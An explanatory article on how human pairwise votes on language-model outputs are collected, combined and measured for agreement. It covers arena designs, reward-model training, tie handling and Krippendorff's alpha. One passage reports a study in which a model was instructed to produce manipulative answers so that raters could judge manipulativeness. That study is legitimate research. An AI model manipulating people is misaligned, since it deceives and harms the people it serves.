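# Combining human judgements of language-model outputs when raters disagree

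## How are human comparisons of model outputs collected?

Most prompts given to a language model have many acceptable outputs. To learn which of two outputs people prefer, researchers show both to a person, called a rater, and ask which is better. The prompt and its two outputs form an item, the rater's answer is a vote, and the quality the rater compares, such as helpfulness, creativity or persuasiveness, is the criterion. Raters often disagree about the same item, so researchers have to combine their votes into one label, usually by taking the most common answer. Statisticians have proposed other rules that give some raters more weight than others, but whether such a rule can work depends on how researchers collected the votes.

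People vote on outputs when nobody can look up the right answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, gives the example of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which can't be checked like a maths answer or tested like software. A rater could also mark each poem out of ten, but two raters may give different marks to a poem they think equally good. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons for their public voting site because they found it hard to get a large crowd to follow one marking scheme. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) adds that people find comparing easier than scoring and do it more consistently. The drawback is that a comparison has a winner even when both outputs are bad.

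Developers use human comparisons to rank models, train reward models and check automated judges. For rankings, they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score s and sets the chance that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). A has a 50 percent chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 73 percent chance when its score is one point higher.

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number estimating how much raters would like the output. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that get high numbers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their reward model on pairs in which a rater had preferred output y_w to output y_l for prompt x. For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the reward and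 σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The σ term is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with rewards in place of scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that when an item has several votes, the standard practice is to train on the majority's choice.

An automated judge is a language model that compares outputs in place of a human rater. Developers check it by counting how often it picks the same winner as the human label. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the judge's score depends partly on which humans supplied the label. Errors on single items can cancel in a leaderboard, which averages over thousands of items, but reward models and checks on judges use each label individually.

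### Setting up a comparison

The mix of prompts can determine the result of a comparison. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on game programming in Python and 53 percent on film recommendations. An organiser who collects mostly prompts like the film ones will find the two models nearly equal, with raters split almost evenly between them.

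Prompts can also be chosen deliberately so that the models' outputs differ. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the probabilities that two models assigned to their own words to calculate how much their outputs differed, and gave raters the most dissimilar pairs first. Among the top fifth of prompts, there were up to 54 percent fewer ties than in a random sample. This saves money, but a win rate from those prompts describes the cases where the models differ most, and raters will probably seem to agree more than they would on ordinary requests.

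The choice of which models to pair has a similar effect. Chiang and colleagues showed closely matched models more often than lopsided pairs, because the result of a lopsided pair is already fairly certain. To keep this from distorting the ranking, they weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair. The weighting corrects the scores, but visitors still face more close calls, which lowers any measure of how much they agree.

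The instructions define what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same two outputs could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages even if no rater made a mistake. If researchers only ask "which is better?", each rater has to pick a criterion, and some of their disagreement comes from interpreting the question differently.

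Long and exact instructions can lead raters to agree on judgements that few other people would make. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at UCLA worked hard to get raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions that leave everyday concepts undefined, a practice round, short tasks (tired raters make mistakes) and a small pilot, so that the organisers can see which disagreements come from a confusing task.

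Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a rough cutoff at 75 percent. Such a test excludes people who do not read the outputs, but also people whose taste differs from the researchers'. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did, so the test does not seem to have inflated agreement within the team.

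Expert raters help with a different error, which is overlooking factual mistakes in the outputs. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons without seeing the model names. The students used a search engine to check facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The site's visitors agreed with these experts a little less often than the experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. When the outputs are two goldfish poems, there is little to look up, so an expert's vote may reflect trained taste instead. The organiser has to decide whether the criterion is meant to measure that.

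Raters should not know which model wrote each output, or they will vote partly on reputation. Even when the names are hidden, the text sometimes reveals which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. Raters who are unsure may also favor whichever output appears first, which would give an advantage to a model that always appears first. Boubdir and colleagues therefore randomized the order of the two outputs.

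Randomising the order of the two outputs once per item is enough to keep a leaderboard fair, but studies of raters need a fresh draw for every rater. If all four raters of an item see the same order, and all lean slightly towards the second position, they will agree for a reason unrelated to the outputs. Separate draws avoid this, provided the organisers also record the order each rater saw. Jha reports that choices in MultiPref, a widely used dataset, favour the second output by 1.78 to 1, which could result from either a habit of the raters or an uneven placing of the models. The effect of position is large among automated judges. When Jha swapped the two outputs, three judges reversed their choice on between 24 and 45 percent of items.

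### Recording and checking the vote

The simplest method requires raters to choose between two outputs. This gives clean data but does not distinguish random guesses from firm preferences. Adding a tie option removes some of the guesses, but a tie is ambiguous. It may mean that both outputs are good, that both are bad, or that the rater did not want to think about it. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Boubdir and colleagues offered "both good" and "both bad" and counted either one as a tie.

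Studies differ just as much in what they do with ties later. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark ties, then dropped every tie before training the reward model. Dropping ties makes raters look more decided than they were. This hardly matters when ties are few, but *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how strongly people prefer one output to another, found that ties made up 26 percent of the votes in its version of MultiPref.

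On a graded ballot, raters mark how much better the preferred output is, for instance "slightly" or "clearly". This distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones, but one rater's "clearly" may be another's "slightly". *ResponseRank* therefore compares strengths only among votes by the same person. Some organisers also record how long each vote took, on the theory that quick votes are confident ones. The times in MultiPref are hard to interpret because they include the time raters spent answering further questions and writing justifications.

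Organisers mix control questions, whose answers they know in advance, in among the real items. An example is a pair in which one output answers the prompt and the other is garbled. A rater who misses several of these is probably not reading. Organisers can also show an item a second time with the positions swapped, to see whether the rater picks the same text again. Both checks help detect inattention, but organisers can learn little from them about a rater's taste. If organisers use a debatable item as a control question, they will exclude people for disagreeing with them.

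A public site where visitors bring their own prompts has no obvious place for control questions, so Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test instead. They calculated how unusual each vote was compared with earlier votes on the same pair of models, multiplied the evidence across a visitor's votes, and tested the result at five random points in the first hundred votes. They tried this on 25 visitors hand-picked for repetitive or meaningless prompts (such as typing "hi" a hundred times) and on 25 ordinary ones. At the stricter setting, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 hand-picked visitors. The test could also flag a sincere visitor who often prefers the less popular model.

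The last decision is how many raters judge each item. With 12,000 votes, a project can collect one vote on each of 12,000 items or four on each of 3,000. Well-known collections differ widely in the number of raters per item.

### A trained team, a public arena and a panel with overlap

The first large effort to collect human comparisons on general requests produced InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, went through screening and an introduction to the project. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from customers using OpenAI's test page. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and skipped prompts that were too unclear. The instructions gave a rule of thumb for borderline cases: "which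 output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine outputs for a prompt. The contractor scored each output from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked them all. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. This takes less work than judging each pair separately, but comparisons from the same ranking are correlated, so when weighing opinions, 36 of them are much closer to one opinion than to 36 independent ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to keep all comparisons from one prompt together in training.

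To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. They acknowledged this as a weakness, since repeated labels would have shown where the contractors disagreed. They also noted that the contractors were mostly English-speaking and did not represent the people who would use the models.

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public instead of a team. It began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, and had collected over three million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The project was called LMArena by then, and the site is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the votes to study changing standards, the platform picks the models, the visitor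 may continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the models' names appear only after the vote. The platform changes the odds of showing each model as models are added and removed.

Arena uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry ranking, which it extends with "style control", an adjustment for an answer's style rather than its content. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the ranking code is open, a fraction of the data is public, and the leaderboard lists only generally available models. LMArena has described the anonymity, changing prompts and rotating users as measures against bias.

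The main advantage of this design is that the voter wrote the prompt and knows what it was for. But visitors are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Each prompt belongs to one visitor, so an item normally gets exactly one vote. The site's early figures of 243,329 conversations and 90,051 users work out to fewer than three votes per person. This gives almost no basis for judging an individual voter, although the total is ample for ranking models.

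MultiPref collects four votes on each of its 10,461 items, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The items were built from 5,323 prompts and six models. Zhang and colleagues report 189 raters, recruited through the online panel Prolific, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. Raters use a five-point scale, which offers a clear or slight preference for either output, or a tie. They also compare the outputs separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so that later readers can see whether two people who disagreed overall were weighing the same things. According to Jha, MultiPref assumes that raters within each of the two groups do not vary. However, the two experts on an item gave different answers about half the time.

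All of these collections compare fairly short texts. *DSArena* (2026) applies the arena format to complete data-science reports, often PDFs or slides, that AI agents have produced from raw data. Users vote between two reports without knowing which system wrote which, and give reasons for their votes. The platform also records objective facts about how each analysis ran and what the report contains. *DSArena* names two earlier specialist platforms, Copilot Arena for code completions inside a programmer's editor and SciArena for questions about scientific literature. The stated reasons matter more for a long report than for a chat reply, because two people can easily read different parts of it. For example, one may vote on the charts while the other checks the statistics.

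### What overlap makes possible

When one of four raters disagrees with the others on an item, an analyst can check how that rater voted on other items. Repeated dissent by the same rater reflects something about that rater, such as carelessness or unusual taste, whereas if a different rater dissents each time, the items are probably hard. Models that estimate a rater's competence from votes alone use these patterns, so the data must include several votes on the same item and an identifier for each rater that stays the same across items.

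Many collections lack either information about the raters or ratings of the same item by several people. PRISM, a 2024 dataset about contested and value-laden subjects, links its ratings to detailed profiles of the participants, which makes it valuable for studying who prefers what. But each conversation has a single participant, so, as Jha points out, no two people rate the same item and there is no disagreement to analyse.

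In HelpSteer2, by contrast, three to five people rated each output from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States took part through Scale AI. They scored each output separately, so preferences have to be derived from differences between scores. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of one point in helpfulness as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. The public release contained only combined scores, without rater identities, and left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ratings with the help of the dataset's creators. These show how often people disagreed on an item, but fitting a competence model would still require knowing which ratings came from the same person.

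*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes MT-Bench as a set of open-ended questions that test how well a chatbot follows instructions over several turns of conversation. Jha counts 3,355 human votes for MT-Bench, each labelled as coming from either one of the benchmark's authors or an expert they recruited. Both groups judged 292 of the same items, which is enough for a small-scale comparison between them.

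Even MultiPref has limited data on individual raters. Its 41,844 votes average roughly 200 per rater, but *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which examines how raters turn separate criteria into an overall verdict, could analyze only 80 raters individually. It required at least 50 votes from each rater in an earlier part of the data and 10 in a later part, and most raters did not meet both minimums.

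Two visitors to an arena never vote on the same prompt, but they do vote on the same models. Aczel and colleagues partly get around the missing overlap by estimating a rater's reliability from how well that person's votes fit the overall ranking of the items compared. The method still needs rater identifiers and a fair number of votes per rater. It also assumes that the better model gives the better answer to every prompt, which is a strong assumption for a request such as a poem about a goldfish.

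### From votes to a label

Majority vote gives each item the label that received the most votes, counting every rater equally. If an item has two votes for the first output, one for the second and one for a tie, the first output becomes the label, even though it doesn't have more than half the votes. According to Kraus and Kroll, the analyst usually then treats the winning label as the ground truth and discards the others.

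The rule gives no answer when raters split evenly, so the analyst needs another rule for those items. Some analysts call the item a tie, some drop it, and some pick a winner by a fixed order of preference. This choice can affect the results. In MultiPref, where each group has only two raters per item, Jha found that the share of items with opposite winners in the expert and crowd labels ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending only on the tie-breaking convention.

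Soft voting keeps the share of votes that each option received. The item above would get the label (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for first output, second output and tie, which distinguishes it from an item on which all four raters chose the first output. Boubdir and colleagues, with up to ten raters per experiment, averaged the votes in this way and called the result a tie when it was close enough, using a threshold of 0.2 for two models of the same family and 0.1 for models of different families. These thresholds were a judgement call, made after looking at how the disagreements were distributed.

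*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of raters who prefer an output as the target for training reward models, so it keeps only items with at least two votes. Without ties, two votes can only be unanimous or evenly split, while four can also split three to one. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of training on noisy preferences, needs less detail and sorts the MultiPref items into those where the raters agreed, those where a minority dissented and those where most chose a tie.

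*ResponseRank* combines the shares with the strength of each preference. A clear vote for the chosen output counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, votes for the other output count the same but negative, and ties count as zero. The sum is then divided by the number of votes. Two clear votes and one slight vote for an output, against one slight vote for its rival, give (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. A reward model trained with this measure scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models, than one trained in the usual way, and it matched the usual model's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. However, the usual model was trained on one randomly drawn vote per pair, while the measure used all four, so matching that score took nearly three times as many votes.

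## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure in pairwise votes?

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree after correcting for chance. Two raters who choose between two outputs by tossing coins will still pick the same one half the time. Raw agreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match, includes these chance matches. Klaus Krippendorff devised alpha for content analysis, in which readers sort material such as newspaper articles into categories. Researchers now also use it to report how much raters agree about model outputs.

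Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e. The observed disagreement, D_o, is how often two votes on the same item differ. The expected disagreement, D_e, is how often two votes would differ if they had nothing to do with the item, estimated from pairs of votes drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more often than chance predicts.

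### From votes to the coefficient

Suppose three raters compare model A with model B on six prompts, and one of them skips an item. These votes are invented:

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | – |
| 5 | B | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | A |

The next step is a coincidence matrix, a table that counts how often each label occurs together with each other label on the same item. The analyst lists every pair of votes in both orders, so an item with m votes has m(m − 1) pairs, and each pair adds 1/(m − 1) to the matrix. With this weight, every vote counts once in the total, however many other votes the item has. Item 1 has six A–A pairs worth a half each, which adds 3 to the A–A cell. Item 2 has two A–A pairs, two A–B pairs and two B–A pairs, which adds 1 to each of those cells. Item 4 has only two votes, so its two B–B pairs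 count fully and add 2. The six items together give:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **B** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The mismatches are off the diagonal and make up 4 of the 17, so D_o = 0.235. Two votes drawn at random from the nine As and eight Bs differ with probability 2 × 9 × 8/(17 × 16), so D_e = 0.529. Alpha is 1 − 0.235/0.529, or 0.56. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for two labels, 1 − (n − 1)o_AB/(n_A n_B), where n is the total number of votes, n_A and n_B are the totals for each label and o_AB is the A–B cell. Here that is 1 − 16 × 2/72, or 0.56 again.

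Alpha can still be calculated with the missing vote, because it uses whatever pairs of votes exist. An item with a single vote, like most of those on Chatbot Arena, has no pairs and is left out. The matrix also doesn't record who cast which vote. Chloe cast both dissenting votes in the example, but alpha would be the same if Ana had cast one of them.

### What a value of 0.5 means

With a large dataset and two equally common labels, votes drawn at random differ half the time, so D_e = 0.5. If P is the raw agreement, D_o is 1 − P, and

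α = 1 − (1 − P)/0.5 = 2P − 1.

An alpha of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 75 percent raw agreement, 0.667 to about 83 percent and 0.8 to 90 percent. With three votes on every item, 75 percent raw agreement means the raters are unanimous on five items in eight and split two to one on the rest. The invented votes also have 75 percent raw agreement (12 of 16 pairs match), but their alpha is a little above 0.5. Part of the difference comes from the weighting, which gives the one pair on item 4 more weight than any other pair, and the rest comes from the small-sample correction.

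Very different sets of votes can produce an alpha of 0.5. Raters might all agree on half the items and vote at random on the other half. Each rater might instead choose the more popular output about 85 percent of the time on every item. Or 85 percent of the raters might share one taste while the other 15 percent have the opposite taste. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from alpha alone, although they call for different ways of combining the votes.

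### When one model wins most of the votes

If the analyst labels each vote with the name of the winning model and one model usually wins, raters will often agree by chance. Suppose model A gets 90 percent of the votes. Two votes drawn at random both go to A 81 percent of the time and both go to B 1 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 82 percent and D_e is 0.18. If the raters agree on 91 percent of pairs, alpha is 1 − 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Raters who agree 75 percent of the time about two evenly matched models get the same alpha.

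Now suppose the analyst tosses a coin for each item to decide which output to call "first", and recodes every vote on that item as first or second. The raters' preferences are the same, so raw agreement is still 91 percent. But A is now "first" on about half the items, so the two labels are about equally common. Chance agreement falls to about 50 percent, and alpha rises to about 1 − 0.09/0.5 = 0.82.

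Both figures are correct, but they have different baselines. The baseline for 0.5 is a group of raters who pick A nine times in ten whatever the item, so a high alpha requires agreement about the few items that B wins. Artstein and Poesio defend this kind of baseline in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They argue that reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, people can reach high agreement by choosing it indiscriminately. In a blind comparison, however, raters can't favour A by name, and people who guess would match about half the time, which is the baseline for 0.82. Coding by a random side is therefore usually better for testing whether raters see the same winner, while coding by model is better for testing whether they can identify the prompts on which the weaker model did well.

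Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with real outputs in *But what is your honest answer?*. They had a language model answer each question twice, once normally and once under instructions designed to provoke manipulation, and asked three raters per question which answer was more manipulative. Raters chose the provoked answer in 72 percent of cases. Independent votes with that split would match about 60 percent of the time, and the raters matched 59 percent of the time, so alpha was close to zero. If the votes were instead coded by a randomly assigned side, chance agreement would be 50 percent and alpha would be about 2 × 0.59 − 1 = 0.18. The uneven labels therefore explain some of the low figure, but agreement on individual questions was weak under either coding.

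When alpha is calculated, the random assignment of an item's two outputs to sides has to be the same for every rater. If a voting page shuffles the outputs separately for each rater, as a good study does, and stores only "left" or "right", each vote first has to be converted to the text the rater chose. Otherwise two raters who always prefer the same text will appear to match only about half the time, and alpha will be near zero despite their perfect agreement.

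### Ties and graded preferences

Ties raise a similar problem, because an analyst can count them in several ways. Suppose two raters judge 100 items. Both choose the first output on 28 items, both choose the second on 28, and both mark a tie on 4. On another 32 items, one rater marks a tie and the other picks a winner, choosing each output 16 times. The raters pick opposite winners on the remaining 8.

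| Treatment of ties | Alpha |
|---|---|
| A third label, as different from either winner as the winners are from each other | 0.38 |
| A midpoint between the two winners | 0.60 |
| Dropped, as if the rater had not voted | 0.75 |

Adding a third label lowers the agreement expected by chance. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people who choose at random among equally likely categories agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Here the extra label still reduces alpha, because so many of the mismatches involve a tie. Dropping ties gives the highest alpha because it removes the items on which only one rater saw a winner. In a dataset with as many ties as MultiPref, the treatment of ties can change alpha a good deal.

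To treat a tie as a midpoint, the analyst needs a difference function, written δ², which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. The general formula is

α = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o_ck δ²_ck / Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck,

where c and k are two different labels, n_c and n_k are their totals, o_ck is their cell in the coincidence matrix and both sums run over every pair of different labels. Krippendorff defines several versions, of which three suit preference votes:

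- **Nominal:** δ² is 1 for any two different labels. "Clearly first" against "slightly first" counts as much as "clearly first" against "clearly second".
- **Ordinal:** the labels have an order but no fixed spacing. The distance between two labels is the number of votes on the labels between them, plus half the votes on each of the two, and δ² is the square of that distance.
- **Interval:** the labels are evenly spaced numbers, and δ² = (c − k)². On a scale from −2 to 2, a one-step difference counts 1, a two-step difference 4 and a disagreement between the ends 16.

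On a five-point preference scale, ordinal or interval alpha is often higher than nominal alpha because most disagreements are small. Suppose raters use all five points equally often, agree exactly on half the items and differ by one step on the other half. Two random votes differ 80 percent of the time, so nominal alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. The average squared difference between two random votes is 4, so interval alpha is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. Ordinal alpha is also 0.875 because raters use the points equally often.

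The order reverses when disagreements are rare but extreme. If the raters agree exactly on 90 percent of the items and choose opposite ends of the scale on the other 10 percent, nominal alpha is 0.875 and interval alpha is 1 − 0.1 × 16/4 = 0.6.

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) shows how much the choice of version can change alpha. Five readers judged how each of 40 newspaper articles presented a political challenger's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were one step apart, and alpha was 0.48 in the nominal version and 0.76 in both the ordinal and interval versions.

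For comparisons of outputs, the higher figure can be misleading. "Slightly first" and "slightly second" are votes for opposite winners, yet they are only two steps apart, the same distance as "clearly first" and a tie. If the votes will be reduced to one winner per item, alpha should measure agreement about the winner. A reported alpha is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they coded the two sides, what they did with ties and which difference function they used.

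### Kappa and related coefficients

Several other coefficients have the form (A_o − A_e)/(1 − A_e), where A_o is observed agreement and A_e is chance agreement. They differ mainly in how they estimate chance. For two labels, a 90 to 10 split and 91 percent raw agreement, the results in a large sample are:

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Fleiss' kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
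| Cohen's kappa, if both raters have the same 90 to 10 split | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Bennett's S | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Fleiss' kappa pools the votes of all raters to estimate chance agreement, as alpha does. With nominal labels the two differ only by a small-sample correction, but Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes on every item. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Hayes and Krippendorff object that it can rise when those frequencies differ between the raters, which is itself a form of disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or Fleiss' kappa for measuring reliability, but they see some merit in Cohen's approach. For example, if a habitually optimistic stock analyst and a habitually pessimistic one both say "buy", the advice is more convincing than if two optimists had said it. In practice,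 Cohen's kappa and the pooled version usually differ little. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with 70 percent agreement, they are 0.348 and 0.341. Cohen's kappa is rarely practical for crowdsourced votes, because a different group of people may judge each item.

S assumes that a guesser uses all labels equally often, so for two labels it's always 2P − 1, the same as alpha in a large sample with a random reference side. But researchers can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 to address the complaint that kappa and alpha can be very low when raw agreement is high. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on items they find hard, and that lopsided votes suggest there are few such items. But votes are also lopsided when raters choose the same model every time out of habit, and AC1 would then be high too. When two labels are equally common overall and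 for each rater, all these coefficients are about 2P − 1, so the choice between them matters much less with a random reference side.

### The 0.800 and 0.667 cut-offs

Researchers often treat data with an alpha of 0.800 or above as reliable, use data between 0.667 and 0.800 for tentative conclusions, and reject anything lower. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, repeats this advice from a 2019 work by Krippendorff and adds that the threshold should be higher if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

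Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that content analysts tended to find insignificant correlations between hand-coded variables when reliability was below 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very tentative about 0.67 in the textbook, and he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis, and they adopted the cut-offs along with it. Medical researchers commonly use a more lenient scale, on which 0.5 counts as "moderate" agreement, but nobody derived that scale or the other cut-offs from an analysis of preference votes.

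There is still a good argument for a demanding standard when each item gets one label and later users treat it as fact. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether the data reflect something in the material that other people could also agree on, or only the idiosyncrasies of the raters. A developer who trains a reward model on one vote per item has the same worry. At an alpha of 0.5 with balanced labels, a second rater would choose the opposite label on one item in four. A cut-off also gives organisers a reason to check whether raters misunderstood the task.

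But the pattern of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors to imitate human coders, and trained a small neural network on the data. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore many of them even at low levels of agreement. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels contained the same errors, its measured accuracy was too high. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 when the features were only weakly related to the correct labels. They used kappa, but alpha gave much the same results. Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement is a poor guide to what a network can learn, but reply that agreement studies are meant to check that the labels capture something real. High agreement isn't enough to show this either, since raters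 can share a prejudice.

Another difficulty is that alpha measures agreement between single votes, while many projects use the majority of several. Suppose two separate panels of five people judge the same items, and alpha is 0.5 with balanced labels. If every rater independently picks the more popular output 85 percent of the time on every item, the two panels' majorities will match on about 95 percent of items. If everyone instead agrees on half the items and picks at random on the rest, the majorities will match on only 75 percent. Both datasets would pass or fail any given cut-off for alpha together.

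Low agreement on a subjective criterion may also be an accurate result. If 60 percent of readers prefer one of two poems, honest raters will split in roughly that proportion because readers respond to the poems differently. An alpha below the customary cut-offs is therefore a reason not to trust individual labels, but a poor reason to discard votes on humour or creativity, where the researcher may want to know how opinion divides.

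### Bootstrap intervals

An alpha calculated from a sample of items would have been somewhat different with other items. No exact formula describes this variation, so analysts usually estimate it with a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data. In the simplest version, the analyst draws items at random with replacement, keeping all the votes on an item together, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates alpha, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

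Hayes and Krippendorff instead draw pairs of votes. Their newspaper example has 239 pairs, and 10,000 rounds of drawing gave an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. From the same rounds, they estimated a 95 percent probability that the true value was below 0.8 and about a 1 percent probability that it was below 0.7. These estimates are more useful than a test of whether alpha is above zero, because raters can agree more than chance would predict and still be too unreliable for the purpose.

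Confidence intervals for alpha are wide in small studies. With two votes on each of 100 items, balanced labels and an alpha of 0.5, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.67. With 1,000 items, it runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. A pilot of 100 items therefore can't show that one set of instructions produces better agreement than another unless the difference is large. Comparisons are more precise when both groups judge the same items and the analyst uses the same random draws for both. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether agreement within a group changed when a language model replaced one of its human members.

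A confidence interval for alpha computed by resampling items reflects only the uncertainty from which items were in the study. It treats the raters as fixed, so it can be narrow even if a different group of people would have agreed much more or much less. If a few people cast most of the votes, the analyst should also resample raters, or at least recalculate alpha with each of those people left out in turn.

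## Why is agreement on subjective criteria often near 0.5 or lower?

When people compare model outputs on a subjective criterion, alpha is often around 0.5 and sometimes close to zero. One of the lowest values comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), in which 288 paid participants read pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive one in each pair. Two people who judged the same pair made the same choice 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

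Other tasks have produced higher values. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, had caregivers and care experts compare replies to a simulated dementia patient. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, asked three freelancers to rate pairs of short stories on several criteria from 1 to 7. Raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) chose between answers from six models, and raters in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) chose between research proposals. For contrast, the table includes *PairPref* (2026), in which two people decided whether a user's known preference was relevant to a new situation. For example, a dislike of spicy food matters for a restaurant booking but not for a tax question.

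| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Manipulativeness of three answers | 3 | 59% on single choices | Near 0 for single choices, 0.20 for the ranking |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Persuasiveness of arguments | About 58 | 56% | 0.118 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Better research proposal | – | – | 0.238 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Preferred answer, ties allowed | 5 | – | 0.47 |
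| Song and colleagues | Quality of dementia care in a reply | 3 | – | 0.59 (ordinal) |
| Pham and colleagues | Stories: creativity | 3 | – | 0.52 |
| | Stories: development | 3 | – | 0.58 |
| | Stories: overall | 3 | – | 0.73 |
| | Stories: plot | 3 | – | 0.75 |
| | Stories: language use | 3 | – | 0.81 |
| *PairPref* | Whether a preference applies | 2 | 99.25% | 0.985 (Cohen's kappa) |

These figures don't all use the same measure. Song and colleagues treated a tie as halfway between a win for one output and a win for the other. On the same votes, Fleiss' kappa, which counts a tie as a third label, was 0.52. The story figures come from only 20 pairs, so the difference in agreement between creativity and language use could be partly due to chance. Agreement is no higher in large general-purpose collections than in the smaller studies. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa, which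 counts large disagreements more heavily, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

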